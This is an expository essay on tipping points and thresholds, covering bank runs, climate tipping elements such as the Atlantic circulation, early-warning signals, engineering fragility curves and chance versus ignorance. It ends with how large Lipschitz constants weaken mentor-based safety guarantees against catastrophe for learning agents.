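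Deposit insurance removes the threshold that fear creates, but bad loans can still make a bank insolvent, and the insurer then bears the loss. The FDIC estimated its loss on SVB at about $16 billion. After SVB and Signature failed, the US Treasury used an emergency power, the systemic risk exception, which GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) describes as part of an effort to stabilise the banking sector. The authorities announced they would cover all deposits at the two banks. Investment Executive's *Lessons from a modern run on the bank*, citing the FDIC study, reports that money kept leaving after the announcement. Across the banking system, the unusual outflows lasted only two days and had stopped by 14 March, according to the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics (2024).

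A central bank can also help by lending to the bank against its loans, so that it doesn't have to sell them. Suppose the central bank lends no more than a sale would have raised, 70 per cent of face value, and ignore the interest. The bank can then borrow 63 and meet withdrawals of 83. When the loans mature they still repay 90, which covers the 63 it borrowed and the 17 it owes to those who stayed. The threshold of 43 disappears because it came from the losses on early sales. Cipriani and colleagues found that the banks that survived runs in March 2023 borrowed from the Federal Reserve and the Federal Home Loan Banks (government-sponsored lenders owned by their member banks) and raised the interest they paid on deposits, rather than selling securities to get through.

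This works only if the loans really are worth 90 and the bank has them ready to pledge. SVB had too little cash and collateral to meet the withdrawals requested for 10 March. Diamond and Dybvig add that a central bank encourages banks to take risks if it always rescues them, but that if it decides case by case, depositors can't be sure it will lend. That doubt can start a run. Diamond and Dybvig argue that this happened in the 1930s, when the Federal Reserve lent too little.

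## Climate tipping elements and the loss of a stable state

Some parts of the climate may have two possible states under the same conditions, as the bank does in Diamond and Dybvig's model. The Greenland ice sheet, for instance, can survive at temperatures too warm for a new ice sheet to grow there. Its state depends on its past, rather than on expectations as in the bank's case.

### How a stable state disappears

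One equation is enough to show the mechanism:

dx/dt = h + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, h is an outside condition such as warming, and dx/dt is the speed at which x changes. The system can rest wherever dx/dt is zero. At h = 0, that happens at x = −1, 0 and 1. A system nudged slightly away from −1 or 1 returns, so both states are stable. At x = 0, the slightest nudge sends the system towards −1 or 1, so 0 is the boundary between the two stable states.

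Suppose the system starts in the lower state and h rises slowly.

| h | Lower stable state | Boundary | Upper stable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | −0.88 | −0.21 | 1.09 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 1.13 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | −0.52 | 1.15 |
| 0.39 | None | None | 1.16 |

The lower state and the boundary move towards each other and meet at x = −0.58, when h is about 0.385. At higher values of h neither exists, and the system moves to the only remaining resting state, at about x = 1.15. Mathematicians call this a saddle-node bifurcation, or a fold bifurcation because a graph of the resting states against h folds back on itself.

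Lowering h to 0.38 again does not bring the system back, because the upper state still exists there. That state disappears only at h = −0.385, where x drops from 0.58 to −1.15. Between −0.385 and 0.385 the system can be in either state, depending on its history, which is called hysteresis. Reversing the effect of a rise in h from 0.38 to 0.39 therefore requires lowering h by nearly 0.78.

The lower state also rises increasingly steeply with h before it vanishes. Its slope is 0.5 at h = 0 and about 5 at h = 0.38, and it grows without limit as h approaches the fold. The final state therefore fails the Lipschitz condition both just before the jump and at it, like the surviving fraction of fibres in a bundle, even though the equation is smooth. Two systems that start at the same x with slightly different values of h stay close at first and separate later, as the eroding dams did.

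### Shocks and speed

A slow change in h is only one way to tip the system. *Earth System tipping points and risks* (Abrams, Armstrong McKay and colleagues, 2025), part of the Global Tipping Points Report 2025, also describes tipping caused by a random shock or by a change that is too fast.

A shock can push x over the boundary while the lower state still exists, which researchers call noise-induced tipping. The shock has to move x by 1 at h = 0, but only by 0.45 at h = 0.30 and 0.11 at h = 0.38. For example, a marine heatwave can kill a coral reef that would have survived the average temperature.

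Rate-induced tipping is stranger, because every level that the outside condition passes through would be safe if the change stopped there for good. A small alteration to the equation shows how this can happen:

dx/dt = (x + s) − (x + s)³

Changing s moves both stable states and the boundary by the same amount, so no fixed value of s is more dangerous than any other. The lower state is always at −1 − s and the boundary at −s. Now let s rise at a constant speed r, and let y = x + s be the system's position relative to the moving boundary. Then

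dy/dt = r + y − y³

This is the first equation with the speed r in place of the level h, so the lower state vanishes when r exceeds 0.385. If s rises by 3 at a speed of 0.3, the system lags a little but ends up in the lower state. With the same rise at a speed of 0.5, the boundary overtakes the system after about 5 units of time, and the system ends up in the upper state.

Someone who tested every value of s by holding it constant would find them all safe. The danger depends on how fast s changes, so no map of safe levels can show it.

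The three routes to tipping call for different precautions. Limiting the level of warming helps against a fold, and limiting its speed helps against rate-induced tipping. Abrams and colleagues recommend reducing the other stresses on a system so that it can withstand larger shocks.

### Estimated thresholds

Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022) compiled the standard list of tipping elements, the large parts of the climate that may have tipping points, in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*. They reviewed evidence from models, observations and the distant past, and found nine elements that matter to the whole planet and seven with mainly regional effects. They also require the final push past a tipping point to be within the climate's natural variability of about 0.2°C, whereas the nuclear engineers' definition of a cliff edge doesn't specify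 how small the push must be.

The table gives their estimates for the best-known elements, in degrees of global warming since pre-industrial times. The coral threshold is a newer estimate from *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A* (McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta, 2025). The 2022 estimate was 1.5°C, with a range of 1 to 2°C.

| Element | Best estimate | Range | Time the change takes |
|---|---|---|---|
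| Warm-water corals | 1.2°C | 1.0–1.5°C | About 10 years |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C | 0.8–3.0°C | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C | 1.0–3.0°C | 2,000 years (500–13,000) |
| Sinking of water in the Labrador and Irminger Seas | 1.8°C | 1.1–3.8°C | 10 years (5–50) |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C | 2.0–6.0°C | 100 years (50–200) |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0°C | 1.4–8.0°C | 50 years (15–300) |

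Armstrong McKay and colleagues have high confidence in their thresholds for the ice sheets and low confidence in those for the Amazon and the Atlantic circulation. The temperature ranges they give mostly reflect uncertainty about where each threshold is. Greenland's range of 0.8°C to 3°C, for example, doesn't mean that the ice sheet would melt a little at the lower temperature and completely at the higher one.

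As the surface of the Greenland ice sheet melts, it sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Evidence from the past and from models suggests that ice covers the whole island only when warming is below about 0.3 to 0.5°C, but an existing ice sheet can persist above that. Estimates of the upper threshold differ between models. One model that simulates the ice and atmosphere together showed no point of total collapse, although some of the loss became irreversible at about 2 to 2.5°C. Abrams and colleagues nevertheless have high confidence that both the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets have tipping points, and think both have been at risk since warming reached 1°C, if not earlier.

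Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground below sea level. In places this ground slopes down towards the interior, so when the edge of the ice retreats, the ice there is thicker and more of it flows into the sea. In 2022 the edge of the grounded part of Thwaites Glacier was about 30 km from a ridge on the seabed and retreating by roughly 1 km a year.

Trees in the Amazon return about a third of the basin's rain to the air, where it can fall again, so losing forest dries out the forest that remains. Armstrong McKay and colleagues report an estimate that about 40 per cent of the Amazon could persist either as forest or as something closer to savanna. Their threshold of 3.5°C does not account for deforestation, which had removed about 17 per cent of the forest since the 1970s and probably lowers the threshold. How close the Amazon is to tipping therefore depends on forest loss as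 well as temperature.

Corals are the only case in the table where researchers say the tipping point is being reached now. Overheated corals expel the algae that feed them, turn white, and often die. McField and colleagues put current warming at about 1.35°C, above their central estimate of 1.2°C for the tipping point. From 2023 to 2025, more than 80 per cent of the world's warm-water reefs experienced enough heat to cause bleaching. That figure doesn't show how many corals died, and McField and colleagues expect the timing and severity of reefs' responses to vary. They acknowledge that warming had already passed 1.2°C by the time of the 2023 report, but they make the claim now because of the bleaching since then and because 1.5°C now looks certain to arrive within a decade. Their claim is a judgement about many local thresholds, none of which is exactly at 1.2°C.

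### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, carries warm, salty water north near the surface. There the water cools, becomes denser, sinks and flows back south at depth. Salt also makes the water denser, so if the circulation weakens and brings less salt north, the northern water becomes lighter and the circulation weakens further.

New simulations give reason to doubt that the danger begins at any particular temperature. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) raised carbon dioxide in a climate model to about four times its pre-industrial level at three speeds.

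| Rise in CO₂, parts per million per year | Result | Warming when the collapse began |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Strong throughout, up to 5.5°C | No collapse |
| 2.5 | Collapse | 2.02°C |
| 5.0 | Collapse | 1.99°C |

Carbon dioxide is currently rising by about 2.6 parts per million a year.

In the slow run, which lasted 1,750 years, the surface and the deep ocean became lighter at the same rate, so surface water could still sink. Greater evaporation left the Atlantic saltier, and shrinking sea ice exposed more water to the cold air. In the fast runs, the surface became lighter before the deep ocean could adjust, so the sinking stopped.

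Van Westen and colleagues also reproduced the effect in a model that divides the Atlantic into five boxes. In the first version, warming the northern Atlantic air by 5°C removed the strong circulation's stable state, however slow the warming. They then let warmer water reduce the amount of fresh water entering the ocean. With that change, the circulation survived 5°C of warming at 0.01°C a year but collapsed at 0.05°C a year. The mechanism is more complicated than in the equation with s, because fast warming in the box model carries the ocean past a fold that is itself moving. In both, however, approaching a level quickly can cause a collapse that approaching it slowly would not.

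The result depends on how the simulations began. Van Westen and colleagues added 0.45 million cubic metres of extra fresh water per second to the North Atlantic throughout. They regard this as a correction, because models like theirs make the circulation too stable. When they added 0.18 million instead, the circulation recovered under an intermediate emissions scenario in which it had collapsed with the larger amount. They do not know whether the collapse would be permanent, so they avoid calling it a tipping point. In Live Science's *The pace of climate change matters more than overall heat*, the oceanographer Jenny Mecking, who was not involved, said that this study alone cannot establish how fast carbon dioxide can safely rise.

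In a related experiment, Börner, von der Heydt and colleagues (2026) looked for the boundary between recovery and collapse. In *Critical ocean physics on the edge of AMOC instability*, they repeatedly averaged two simulated oceans, one with a strong circulation of about 21 million cubic metres per second and one with none. The first round produced two intermediate oceans with strengths of 7.6 and 7.2 million. Both weakened to below 4 million within five years, but one eventually recovered and the other collapsed. Further rounds revealed an unstable state at about 3.2 million, which corresponds to the boundary in the simple equation.

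For several years, an observer measuring only the strength of the circulation could not have told those two oceans apart. The model held the atmosphere and sea ice fixed, so it can't show how close the real Atlantic is to such a boundary.

In June 2026, 61 specialists met to discuss whether the Atlantic Ocean circulation could collapse. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that they broadly agreed the circulation will weaken as the climate warms. They disagreed about whether it has weakened since 1850 and whether realistic emissions could push it past a tipping point. They also found the evidence for total collapses in the distant past less convincing than researchers once did.

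Their report criticises experiments that force a collapse by adding fresh water, often far more than Greenland's melting ice could supply. A warmer atmosphere that keeps the ocean from losing heat seems a more likely cause. Van Westen and colleagues partly address this objection. In their simulations, rising carbon dioxide triggers the collapse, but the added fresh water makes the circulation susceptible to it.

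### Critical slowing down

A system near a fold recovers slowly from small disturbances. In the first equation, a small displacement from the lower state shrinks at the rate 3x² − 1, which is 2 at h = 0 and falls to zero at the fold. Researchers call this effect critical slowing down, and it could provide a warning before the system tips.

Scientists cannot deliberately disturb the Atlantic to time its recovery, but they can measure how it responds to constant disturbance by the weather. If recovery is slow, the effects of these disturbances accumulate, so the measurements vary more and each one is closer to the previous one. Statisticians call this closer resemblance higher autocorrelation. The table shows both effects for the simple equation under small random shocks of constant strength.

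| h | Recovery time | Variance, compared with h = 0 | Autocorrelation after one unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.20 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.30 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.42 |
| 0.38 | 5.3 | 10.5 | 0.83 |

Boulton, Lenton and Boers looked for this signal in satellite records of the Amazon's vegetation. Armstrong McKay and colleagues cite this work as showing that about 76 per cent of the forest has lost resilience. Indirect measurements of the Atlantic circulation have shown similar signs.

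Such findings suggest that a system is becoming less stable, but they don't show when it will tip. Most of the change in the table comes at the end. Between h = 0 and h = 0.20, the recovery rate falls from 2 to about 1.3. A straight line through those two values reaches zero at h = 0.59, far beyond the real fold at 0.385. Reactor operators who extrapolate a curved plot of neutron counts can make the same mistake.

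The signal can also be a false alarm. If the random shocks become 50 per cent stronger, the variance rises 2.25-fold, almost as much as when h rises from 0 to 0.30, although the system is as stable as before. Autocorrelation is a useful check because stronger shocks alone don't change it. But it too can rise without any loss of stability if the shocks start to last longer, as when dry years come in runs.

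Other systems tip without slowing down first. A large shock can tip a system that is far from a fold. Börner and colleagues note that the usual indicators should not be expected to work for rate-induced tipping, because they assume the system stays close to equilibrium. Titus and Gelbaum (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, describe a case where the signal reverses. If the range of states from which a system can recover narrows and the pull back toward equilibrium strengthens, the system returns faster after small disturbances, so variance and autocorrelation fall. The system still becomes easier to tip, because a smaller shock can push it out of that range.

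Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, reviewed the literature and concluded that slowing down does not precede every sudden shift and can also occur without one. Even where the signal exists, it is hard to detect in short, noisy records, and direct measurements of the Atlantic circulation cover only about 20 years. The specialists at the 2026 workshop judged these statistical warnings "not yet fit for purpose in real-world application", partly because of false positives. Beehives offer far more data and many more collapses, but a 2026 study of honey bee colonies still found no warning that could be acted on (*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*).

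A physical measurement may be more useful than a statistical one. Börner and colleagues support tracking whether exchanges of heat and fresh water with the air are, on balance, making the surface of the northern Atlantic lighter or denser. In simulations by van Westen and colleagues, this balance changed sign when a collapse began, but not when the circulation survived. The measurement works even when the ocean is far from equilibrium, but it detects a collapse that is already starting, so it leaves less time than a true early warning would.

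### Transitions that give little warning

Physicists distinguish two kinds of abrupt change in matter. In a first-order transition, such as water boiling, a property jumps. In a second-order transition, such as iron losing its magnetism when heated, the property changes continuously, but fluctuations grow and recovery slows as the transition approaches. *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions* (2021) points out that many tipping points resemble first-order transitions, while the standard warning signals belong to second-order ones. One way to reconcile the two is that a system's recovery can slow near a fold, but a shock may carry the system over the boundary before the slowing becomes noticeable.

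In a mixed-order transition, a property jumps, as in boiling water, but the system also has some of the mathematical features of a gradual transition. Korbel, Thurner and Havlin investigate how these transitions arise in *Microscopic origin of abrupt mixed-order phase transitions* (2025). The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, describes them as hard to predict and quotes Korbel's view that they occur in many natural and social systems. The study's evidence comes entirely from computer simulations, so how often they occur outside physics remains an open question.

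*The microscopic origin of abrupt transitions in interdependent systems* (2024) reports laboratory measurements of an abrupt transition in two linked networks of superconductors, materials that lose their electrical resistance when cold enough. During the transition between the normal and superconducting states, the resistance stayed on a long plateau while small local changes spread through the networks, each setting off others. Then the whole system switched. The plateau lasted longer in larger systems. Someone watching only the total resistance could have mistaken a transition already under way for stability.

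### Gradual responses and brief overshoots

Some large changes in the climate have no tipping point. Arctic summer sea ice was on the original list of tipping elements because dark water absorbs more sunlight than ice does, which causes more melting. Armstrong McKay and colleagues removed it. Like most feedbacks, this one amplifies the change but is too weak to sustain it if warming stops. The ice has shrunk roughly in proportion to total emissions.

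Many local thresholds can add up to a gradual global response. Deposits of frozen methane under the sea may each have a tipping point, but at different temperatures, so Armstrong McKay and colleagues expect total methane release to remain roughly proportional to warming. Corals respond less gradually, because a single heatwave can bleach reefs across a thousand kilometres.

*Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (Hillebrand et al., 2020) combined 36 meta-analyses covering more than 4,600 measured effects on natural communities and rarely detected a threshold. In most cases, the effects became larger and more variable as environmental pressure increased. The paper's simulations showed that fairly small variations in the data can hide a real threshold, so the result is weak evidence that any particular ecosystem lacks one. It is stronger evidence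 against assuming that ecosystems generally have a safe limit that researchers can measure.

A slow system can also cross a threshold and still recover. In the first equation, suppose h rises from 0.38 to 0.40. The lower state no longer exists, but x moves very slowly past its former position, taking about 11 units of time to get from −0.63 to −0.34. If h falls back to 0.30 within that time, x returns to the lower state; otherwise it continues to the upper state. A larger overshoot leaves much less time. At h = 0.60, x covers the same distance in about 1.2 units.

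Ice sheets probably allow the longest overshoots. Greenland's ice sheet would take around 10,000 years to melt if warming stayed just above its threshold, but could take as little as 1,000 if warming went far above it. Abrams and colleagues accept that a quick return below the threshold could prevent a slow system from collapsing, but warn that this is no longer possible once the change is complete. Reefs allow far less time because they can die within about a decade. McField and colleagues say that keeping working reefs on any meaningful scale would require warming to settle below 1.2°C, with as small and brief an overshoot as possible.

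## Whether the probability jumps or only the outcome

Someone who assumes that catastrophe risk varies smoothly can accept that dams, shells, banks and ice sheets have thresholds. The assumption concerns the probability of harm, which can rise gradually even though each dam either holds or fails. The argument has four steps:

1. Loads and strengths vary at random.
2. The probability of failure at a given load is an average over that variation.
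3. An average over a spread-out threshold rises gradually.
4. The risk is therefore Lipschitz continuous even when the outcome is not.

The arithmetic holds up well. It is less clear that the variation is really random, or wide enough to matter.

### How averaging turns a jump into a slope

Suppose the dam in the reservoir model fails whenever the water level x exceeds θ, with no gradual rise in between. If θ is always 0.5, the risk of holding the water jumps from 0 to 1 there. Now let θ vary from night to night, as the wind, the waves and the wetness of the soil change. Suppose it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0.5 and standard deviation s. The risk of holding at x is the probability that tonight's θ is below x:

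risk(x) = Φ((x − 0.5)/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The slope of the risk at any level is the height of the bell curve there, which is greatest in the middle:

L = 1/(s√(2π)) ≈ 0.4/s

A standard deviation of 0.1 gives L = 4, and one of 0.01 gives L = 40.

Random variation in the load has the same effect. *Beyond the Factor of Safety* (Schultz, Gouldby and colleagues, 2010), a report for the US Army Corps of Engineers, defines the safety margin as strength minus load. If strength and load are independent and normally distributed, the variance of the margin is the sum of their variances. Standard deviations of 0.08 for the strength and 0.06 for the load give 0.1 for the margin, so L is again 4.

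Averaging over flaw sizes can remove even the infinite steepness in Koiter's law for shells. If flaw sizes in a batch of shells are spread evenly from zero to a tenth of the wall thickness, the law with b = −1 implies that each increase in load of 1% of the ideal buckling load causes at most about another 6% of the batch to fail.

But averaging does not remove a jump if some of the probability is concentrated at a single value. Suppose one night in ten a faulty controller floods the valley by opening every gate as soon as the water reaches its set point of 0.5. The risk then jumps at 0.5, however much the strength of the dam varies. This can happen in practice because automatic controls and written rules often take effect at exact values.

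### Fragility curves

Engineers plot this averaged risk against the load as a fragility curve. They introduced these curves in the early 1980s to assess nuclear plants, according to *Assessment of the lognormality assumption of seismic fragility curves using non-parametric representations* (2014). *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis of functional risk curves based on Gaussian processes* (2017) points out that the curve can also represent the distribution of the greatest load a structure can bear without damage, which is θ here.

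Most earthquake curves use a lognormal formula:

P(failure at load a) = Φ(ln(a/m)/σ)

Here m is the load at which the probability of failure is one half, and σ is the spread of the threshold on a logarithmic scale.

Hazus, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's software for estimating disaster losses, uses such curves. For complete structural damage to a small wood-framed house built to a strict earthquake code, its technical manual gives a median m of 2.01 g and a spread σ of 0.64, where g is the acceleration of gravity. The median comes from an estimate of how far the frame can sway, converted into ground acceleration. The spread combines 0.4 for uncertainty about the damage threshold with 0.5 for variation in the ground motion (√(0.4² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.64). The probability of complete damage is about 1.5 per cent at 0.5 g, 14 per cent at 1 g and 32 per cent at 1.5 g. The curve rises gently,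 with a maximum slope of only 0.38 per g.

Engineers can also base a curve on expert judgement, records of past failures, computer models or a mixture of these. In *Seismic Fragility Analysis of Concrete Gravity Dams*, Ghanaat, Patev and Chudgar (2012) simulated earthquakes with randomly sampled inputs to see whether a dam slides at its base or along the joints between layers of concrete. In *Fragility analysis of concrete gravity dams*, Tekie and Ellingwood studied Bluestone Dam in West Virginia, designed in the late 1930s, and found that the largest flood that engineers now plan for would probably crack the dam at its base but was unlikely to make it unstable. The strongest credible earthquake would probably make it slide. Cracking and sliding need separate curves, and a gentle curve for cracking is no evidence that the risk of losing the dam also rises gently.

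A fitted curve also doesn't show that the true risk is smooth. A lognormal curve is smooth whatever the data look like, and according to the 2014 paper, engineers assume this shape almost unanimously, largely because it makes calculation easier. Schultz and colleagues explain that the curve's shape describes uncertainty about the load at which a system will fail, and they draw the curve as a step for a brittle, well-understood system.

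### Chance and ignorance

That uncertainty can come from chance variation, which engineers call "aleatory", or from ignorance, which they call "epistemic". Schultz and colleagues class uncertainty about the water level against a levee as aleatory, because the level varies naturally. They class uncertainty about the strength of an existing structure as mainly epistemic, because its shape and materials are fixed even if nobody has measured them.

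Suppose an operator thinks that θ is about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and holds the water at 0.45. The calculated risk is 0.31 whether the spread comes from chance or ignorance, but the consequences differ:

| | θ changes at random every night | θ is fixed but unknown |
|---|---|---|
| True risk of one night at 0.45 | 0.31 | 0 or 1 |
| Calculated probability of surviving 100 nights | About 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.69 |

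If θ is fixed, the dam either holds every night or fails on the first. The true risk still jumps at θ, and only the operator's estimate of it rises gradually.

The same applies to the Greenland ice sheet, whose threshold is estimated to lie between 0.8°C and 3.0°C of warming. If the probability is spread evenly over that range, the chance of crossing the threshold rises by only about 45 percentage points per degree, but that gradual rise mostly reflects scientists' uncertainty about where a single ice sheet's threshold lies.

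In *Investigation of the Applicability of the System Reliability Analysis Method*, Ryzhov, Svitelman and colleagues (2026) traced a cliff edge to ignorance of this kind. They simulated an experiment in which engineers overheated a mock bundle of reactor fuel and then flooded it with water. When they varied the inputs within their measurement errors, some runs showed far more melting than others. The error in measuring the electric power mostly determined which runs those were. The experiment took place once, at one actual power, so the share of runs with heavy melting reflects the analysts' knowledge of that power.

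### Why a guarantee gains nothing from ignorance

The proofs by Plaut and colleagues require the actual probability that the agent causes a catastrophe to vary gently. A gently varying estimate of that probability is not enough. Suppose θ is fixed at 0.47 and the agent knows that holding at 0.46 is safe. If it takes L = 4 from the operator's fragility curve, it will infer that the risk at 0.48 is at most 0.08, even though holding there is certain to destroy the dam.

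Destroying a dam's drilling records would not move the threshold, but it might raise the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.2. That would halve L and let the agent certify steps twice as long on the same dam, though the guarantee would be no stronger. A careful survey would raise L and shorten the steps, also without moving the threshold.

An operator can still give a guarantee about the average over its beliefs. If a thousand dams have thresholds that follow the operator's distribution, about 310 will fail at 0.45, and the share that fails rises with a slope of at most 4. This guarantee is useful to an insurer who covers all thousand but less useful to people living below one dam, and it depends on the distribution being right. The analysis of the I-35W bridge left out the gusset plates, so a probability calculated from it would have been badly wrong. *Interpretation of probability in structural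 safety* (2025) discusses how closely one should expect such calculations to match observed failures.

A guarantee about the true risk needs an L calculated from only the random part of the spread. In the earlier example, the strength had a standard deviation of 0.08 and the load one of 0.06. If the dam already exists and its strength is fixed, only the load is random, so the true L is 0.4/0.06, or nearly 7, instead of 4. The error can be much larger. If the standard deviation is 0.0995 from ignorance and 0.01 from chance, the combined figure is still 0.1, but the true L is 40.

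This mistake is easy to make. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, report that engineering calculations still often mix the two kinds of uncertainty. They argue that when knowledge is incomplete, a single failure probability hides the uncertainty about the probability itself. Even the random part has to be estimated from limited records. To calculate the wind load on a building, for instance, engineers use past measurements to estimate how the wind varies, which Li and colleagues describe as looking "with imperfect glasses at a random reality".

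### Where chance ends

The boundary between chance and ignorance is partly the modeller's choice. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic (ignorance) if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory (chance) otherwise. By that test, uncertainty about tomorrow's rain is partly epistemic for someone who could get a forecast and aleatory for someone who couldn't.

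Describing the situation in more detail can therefore make the risk curve steeper. *Collapse Fragility Curves for Concrete Dams* compares 37 ways of measuring how strongly an earthquake shakes a dam, and finds that one gives the smallest spread. Two earthquakes that look equally strong on a cruder measure can differ in ways that affect the dam, and those differences look like chance until someone measures them.

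A practical test is whether the outcome would vary if the same situation recurred. If a water gauge has a new random error every night, that error smooths the risk attached to a given reading, because the true level differs each time the gauge shows 0.48. A constant error, such as always reading 10 cm too low, does not smooth the risk. The branching model of neutrons also describes genuine chance, since two identical tanks with k slightly above 1 can behave differently.

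### When the whole rise fits inside one step

Even if the variation is entirely random, it may be too narrow to keep the probability from jumping. Suppose the threshold varies around 0.5 as before, but an agent can change the water level only in steps of 0.05, and one step takes it from 0.475 to 0.525.

| Standard deviation | L | Risk at 0.475 | Risk at 0.525 | Longest step that adds at most 0.02 to the risk bound |
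|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 40 | 0.006 | 0.994 | 0.0005 |
| 0.001 | 400 | Almost 0 | Almost 1 | 0.00005 |

In a reservoir 50 metres deep, the longest steps in the last column are 25 cm, 2.5 cm and 2.5 mm. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the agent's single step of 0.05 raises the probability of disaster from near 0 to near 1. The Lipschitz bound on that increase is 40 × 0.05 = 2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot rise by more than 1.

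Many operations proceed in large steps. The workers at Tokaimura added uranium a batch at a time, and the chain reaction began while they were pouring the seventh. A risk curve that rose gradually over a few grams would not have helped them, because each batch was much larger than that.

The slope is large only near the threshold. Four standard deviations below it, the slope for s = 0.01 is about 0.013 instead of 40. Someone who knew the whole curve could take larger steps at low levels, but a single Lipschitz constant has to bound the slope everywhere, including at its steepest point.

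### When safe and unsafe starting points are mixed together

In the reservoir model, one boundary separates safe levels from unsafe ones. The set of starting points that lead to a given final state is called its basin of attraction. In some systems, the boundary between basins is fractal, meaning it has detail at every scale, and starting points that lead to different outcomes are mixed together at ever finer scales.

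Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) worked out how much this limits prediction. Let ε be the error in measuring the starting point. Let f be the fraction of starting points for which an error of that size could change the predicted outcome. For small errors,

f is proportional to ε^α

where α is the uncertainty exponent. At a simple boundary α is 1, so halving the error halves the uncertain fraction. If α is 0.2, halving the uncertain fraction takes 2^(1/0.2) = 2⁵ = 32 times the precision.

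Grebogi, Ott and Yorke (1987, reprinted in Haussermann's *An Introduction to Fractals and Chaos*) studied a pendulum with friction and a regular push, which settles into clockwise or anticlockwise rotation depending on how it starts. They simulated many random starts, changed each starting speed slightly in both directions while keeping the angle the same, and counted how often the final rotation changed. They found an exponent of about 0.275. *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025) reports that in its model of nerve cells, cutting the uncertainty tenfold takes about 400,000 times the precision.

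Outcomes can be far harder to predict in climate models. Mehling, Börner and Lucarini (2023), in *Limits to predictability of the asymptotic state of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning*, joined a simple model of the Atlantic circulation to a fast, chaotic atmosphere. When they started the model from evenly spaced points along a line near the boundary, the circulation survived or collapsed in an irregular pattern. They also cite an exponent of about 0.02 for a model of "Snowball Earth", in which ice can cover the whole planet.

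| System | Exponent α | Extra precision needed to halve the uncertain fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Simple boundary | 1 | 2 times |
| Driven pendulum | 0.275 | About 12 times |
| Model nerve cells | About 0.18 | About 50 times |
| Snowball Earth model | About 0.02 | About 10¹⁵ times |
| Atlantic circulation model | 0.001 to 0.003 | At least 10¹⁰⁰ times |

The last row comes from a theoretical formula. When Mehling and colleagues measured the boundary directly, the exponent was often nearer 0.01, which would still require about 10³⁰ times the precision. The extreme case is a riddled basin, where every point has points of another basin arbitrarily close to it (Aguirre, Viana and Sanjuán, 2009, *Fractal structures in nonlinear dynamics*). *Riddled Basins of Attraction in Systems Exhibiting Extreme Events* (2017) calculates an exponent of about 7 × 10⁻⁷ for one such system, so better measurement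 is practically useless there.

Random disturbances smooth even these patterns. If fresh noise with standard deviation s shifts the starting point along a line, the slope of the averaged risk is at most 0.4/s, however intricate the pattern. The slope is steepest when a single boundary has all the unsafe points on one side. In a finely mixed region, the averaged risk might be close to 0.4 everywhere, which would easily satisfy the Lipschitz condition, but an agent could not find a safe place nearby.

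If no new noise enters the system, each exact starting point has a risk of 0 or 1, and the risk jumps wherever the outcome changes. The uncertainty is then strictly ignorance, but it behaves much like chance because nobody can restart the system at exactly the same point, so repeated trials from the same measured start can end differently. When the exponent is near zero, nobody can realistically reduce the uncertainty either, which makes it aleatory by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's test. A dam with a fixed but unknown strength is different, because one good survey could resolve the uncertainty.

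The chaotic atmosphere in Mehling and colleagues' model also makes the risk of collapse rise gradually instead of jumping at a threshold. The strong circulation stops being stable when a measure of the fresh water entering the ocean passes about 0.927, but can persist for thousands of years afterwards. The probability of collapse within a century is about 0.1 per cent at 0.931 and 5 per cent at 0.934. Mehling and colleagues conclude that a safe limit must be stated with a probability and a time period.

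McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) expected fractal boundaries to be common in typical dynamical systems. The examples here are all models, most with only a few variables, and it is uncertain how often real hazards have fractal boundaries. The simple equations for overtopping and buckling have ordinary boundaries.

### What survives of smooth risk

Most physical hazards involve some fresh randomness, such as waves, traffic or the arrival of the first neutron. This randomness usually gives the risk a finite Lipschitz constant. Exceptions include controls that act at an exact value and models that assign no probabilities to the possible outcomes, such as Diamond and Dybvig's model of bank runs.

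The Lipschitz constant L can still be very large, and the bounds in the safety proofs weaken as it grows. Suppose the water in a 50-metre reservoir rises or falls overnight by an unpredictable amount with a standard deviation of 5 cm, while the strength of the dam is fixed. On a scale from 0 (empty) to 1 (full), the standard deviation s is 0.001 and L is 400. The risk is Lipschitz continuous, but it climbs from 2 to 98 per cent over a range of about 20 cm in the water level.

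## What a threshold does to a guarantee against catastrophe

The bounds in the 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues let a reader calculate how much protection a safety proof still gives when L is as large as 400.

### Learning from a mentor

In each of T rounds, the agent observes its situation x, then either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do there. The payoff μ(x, y) of action y in situation x is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs therefore gives the chance of surviving the whole run, even if the rounds are not independent.

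The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of surviving all T rounds minus the agent's. If the mentor would survive with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability 0.95, the regret is 0.04. The mentor may make mistakes, but Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe. They suggest that if no such mentor is available, it may be better to avoid the application.

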